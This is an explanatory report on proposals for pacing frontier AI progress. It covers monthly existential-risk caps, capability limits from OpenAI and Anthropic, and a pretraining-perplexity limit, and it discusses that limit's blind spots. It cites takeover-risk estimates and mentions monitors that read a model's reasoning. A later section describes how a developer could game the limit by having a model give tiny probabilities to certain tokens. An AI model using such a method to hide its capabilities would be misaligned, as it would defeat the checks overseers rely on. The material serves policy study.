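| Maximum risk | Less than 1% existential risk a month | Forecasts by several outside assessors | Neither directly |

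The second option leaves 5 per cent of computing power for making models more capable. Auditors wouldn't have to decide whether the safety work was really capabilities work, because the company would have to publish that work, and any advance would help its competitors as much as the company itself.

The third option automatically becomes stricter when progress speeds up. At Anthropic's earlier pace of 13.6 index points a year, nine-month-old models are about 10 points behind the newest one, and they would be about 20 points behind if the pace doubled. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait works the same way, but at the earlier pace it holds research models back by only about half a point.

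The group prefers the fourth option because it rewards companies for becoming safer as well as for slowing down. The 1 per cent monthly figure comes from an example in which racing ahead carries a 75 per cent chance of AI takeover and careful regulation cuts it to about 40 per cent. Three companies that each ran a 1 per cent risk every month for a year and a half would together reach about 42 per cent. Over three years, the same monthly risk would bring the total to about 66 per cent, so the limit would have to be lower for a longer slowdown. The assessors would also be estimating something nobody has observed, under heavy pressure from the companies. AI Futures Project staff acknowledge that a government could more easily misuse such subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked.

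Amodei's pacing essays contain limits based on both speed of progress and capability levels. The proposed "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement would cap how fast it proceeds. The broader idea of pacing the frontier concerns when companies reach more dangerous capability levels and how much safety work they finish first.

OpenAI's proposal of 30 November would cap the level of AI capability. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, argue for limits "on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people." Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up. A company with its safeguards ready could advance as fast as it liked, so the proposal would slow progress only where the safeguards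 took longer to build than the models.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Companies that share a limit also need a shared way to measure it. A week earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen (Pachocki, 2026). It applies to the base model, which is the model that pretraining produces. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text.

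For each token, the model gives a probability, p, to the one that actually comes next. Over N tokens:

Log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 to the correct next tokens. Its log-perplexity is 0.66 and its perplexity is 1.93, so on average it is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because the more strongly the model expects a token, the fewer bits a program needs to store it.

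Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as models reach a log-perplexity between about 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know which ones. If the logarithms are natural, this is a perplexity of about 2. Developers would agree not to go below some perplexity limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

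Perplexity has some advantages when companies measure themselves. A tester with access to the base model needs only text the model hasn't seen, and doesn't have to design tasks or pay specialists. The measure doesn't saturate as quickly as most benchmarks. It also works at any degree of automation, so nobody has to settle how much of the progress AI caused. OpenAI published its own figures even though they help competitors see where it stands, because Pachocki thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

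### How much a perplexity limit would miss

OpenAI's figures show the main weakness, which is that such a threshold could miss progress made after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, a model almost three years older. Most of OpenAI's progress between the two came from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering. An industry limit set in 2023 just beyond GPT-4's score might have allowed all of those gains. However, pretraining has improved sharply since GPT-5.3.

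*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives a starker example. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss (log-perplexity), but their capability scores were 127 and 149. This 22-point difference is slightly larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's scale.

The numbers are also easy to misread. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI measured them on held-out code, and Mowshowitz notes that the sample was small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens partway through the series. Comparing companies is even harder because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If one company's model has a log-perplexity of 0.69 on 1,000 tokens, and another company splits the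 same text into 1,300 tokens and predicts it equally well overall, the second model's log-perplexity is 0.53. Measuring per character would remove this distortion.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica reports that Anthropic sees two problems with a limit on pretraining: companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the time to find better ways of training models.

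A company could also game the limit by making its model look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z zero probability, so its perplexity is infinite. A subtler version could give these tokens a probability of e⁻⁵⁰. If one token in a thousand contained a Z, this would add about 0.05 to the log-perplexity, enough to move a model from 0.66, below Pachocki's window, to 0.71, above it. Auditors would probably catch this by reading the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues are less sure that everyone would agree on what counts as gaming when a company changes its training objective for other reasons.

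A perplexity limit caps a level, but its main effect on overall capability would be to slow progress. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) examines reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same base perplexity, capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as at the frontier of such models (interval 35 to 75 per cent). At that rate, a developer that used to gain 10 points a year would still gain about 5 under the limit. If it started 30 points below a danger threshold, it would have almost six years to prepare instead of three, but it would then cross the threshold without breaking the limit. The true slowdown could be smaller, because companies barred from better pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

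If companies kept inventing better pretraining methods but left them unused, progress could jump once they dropped the limit or one of them broke it. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to restrict research on pretraining algorithms too, which would again require inspecting companies' internal work. They still support a perplexity limit as a first standard that people could amend, provided a reasonable third party decides when a company has reached it. Pachocki doesn't name that third party in his proposal.
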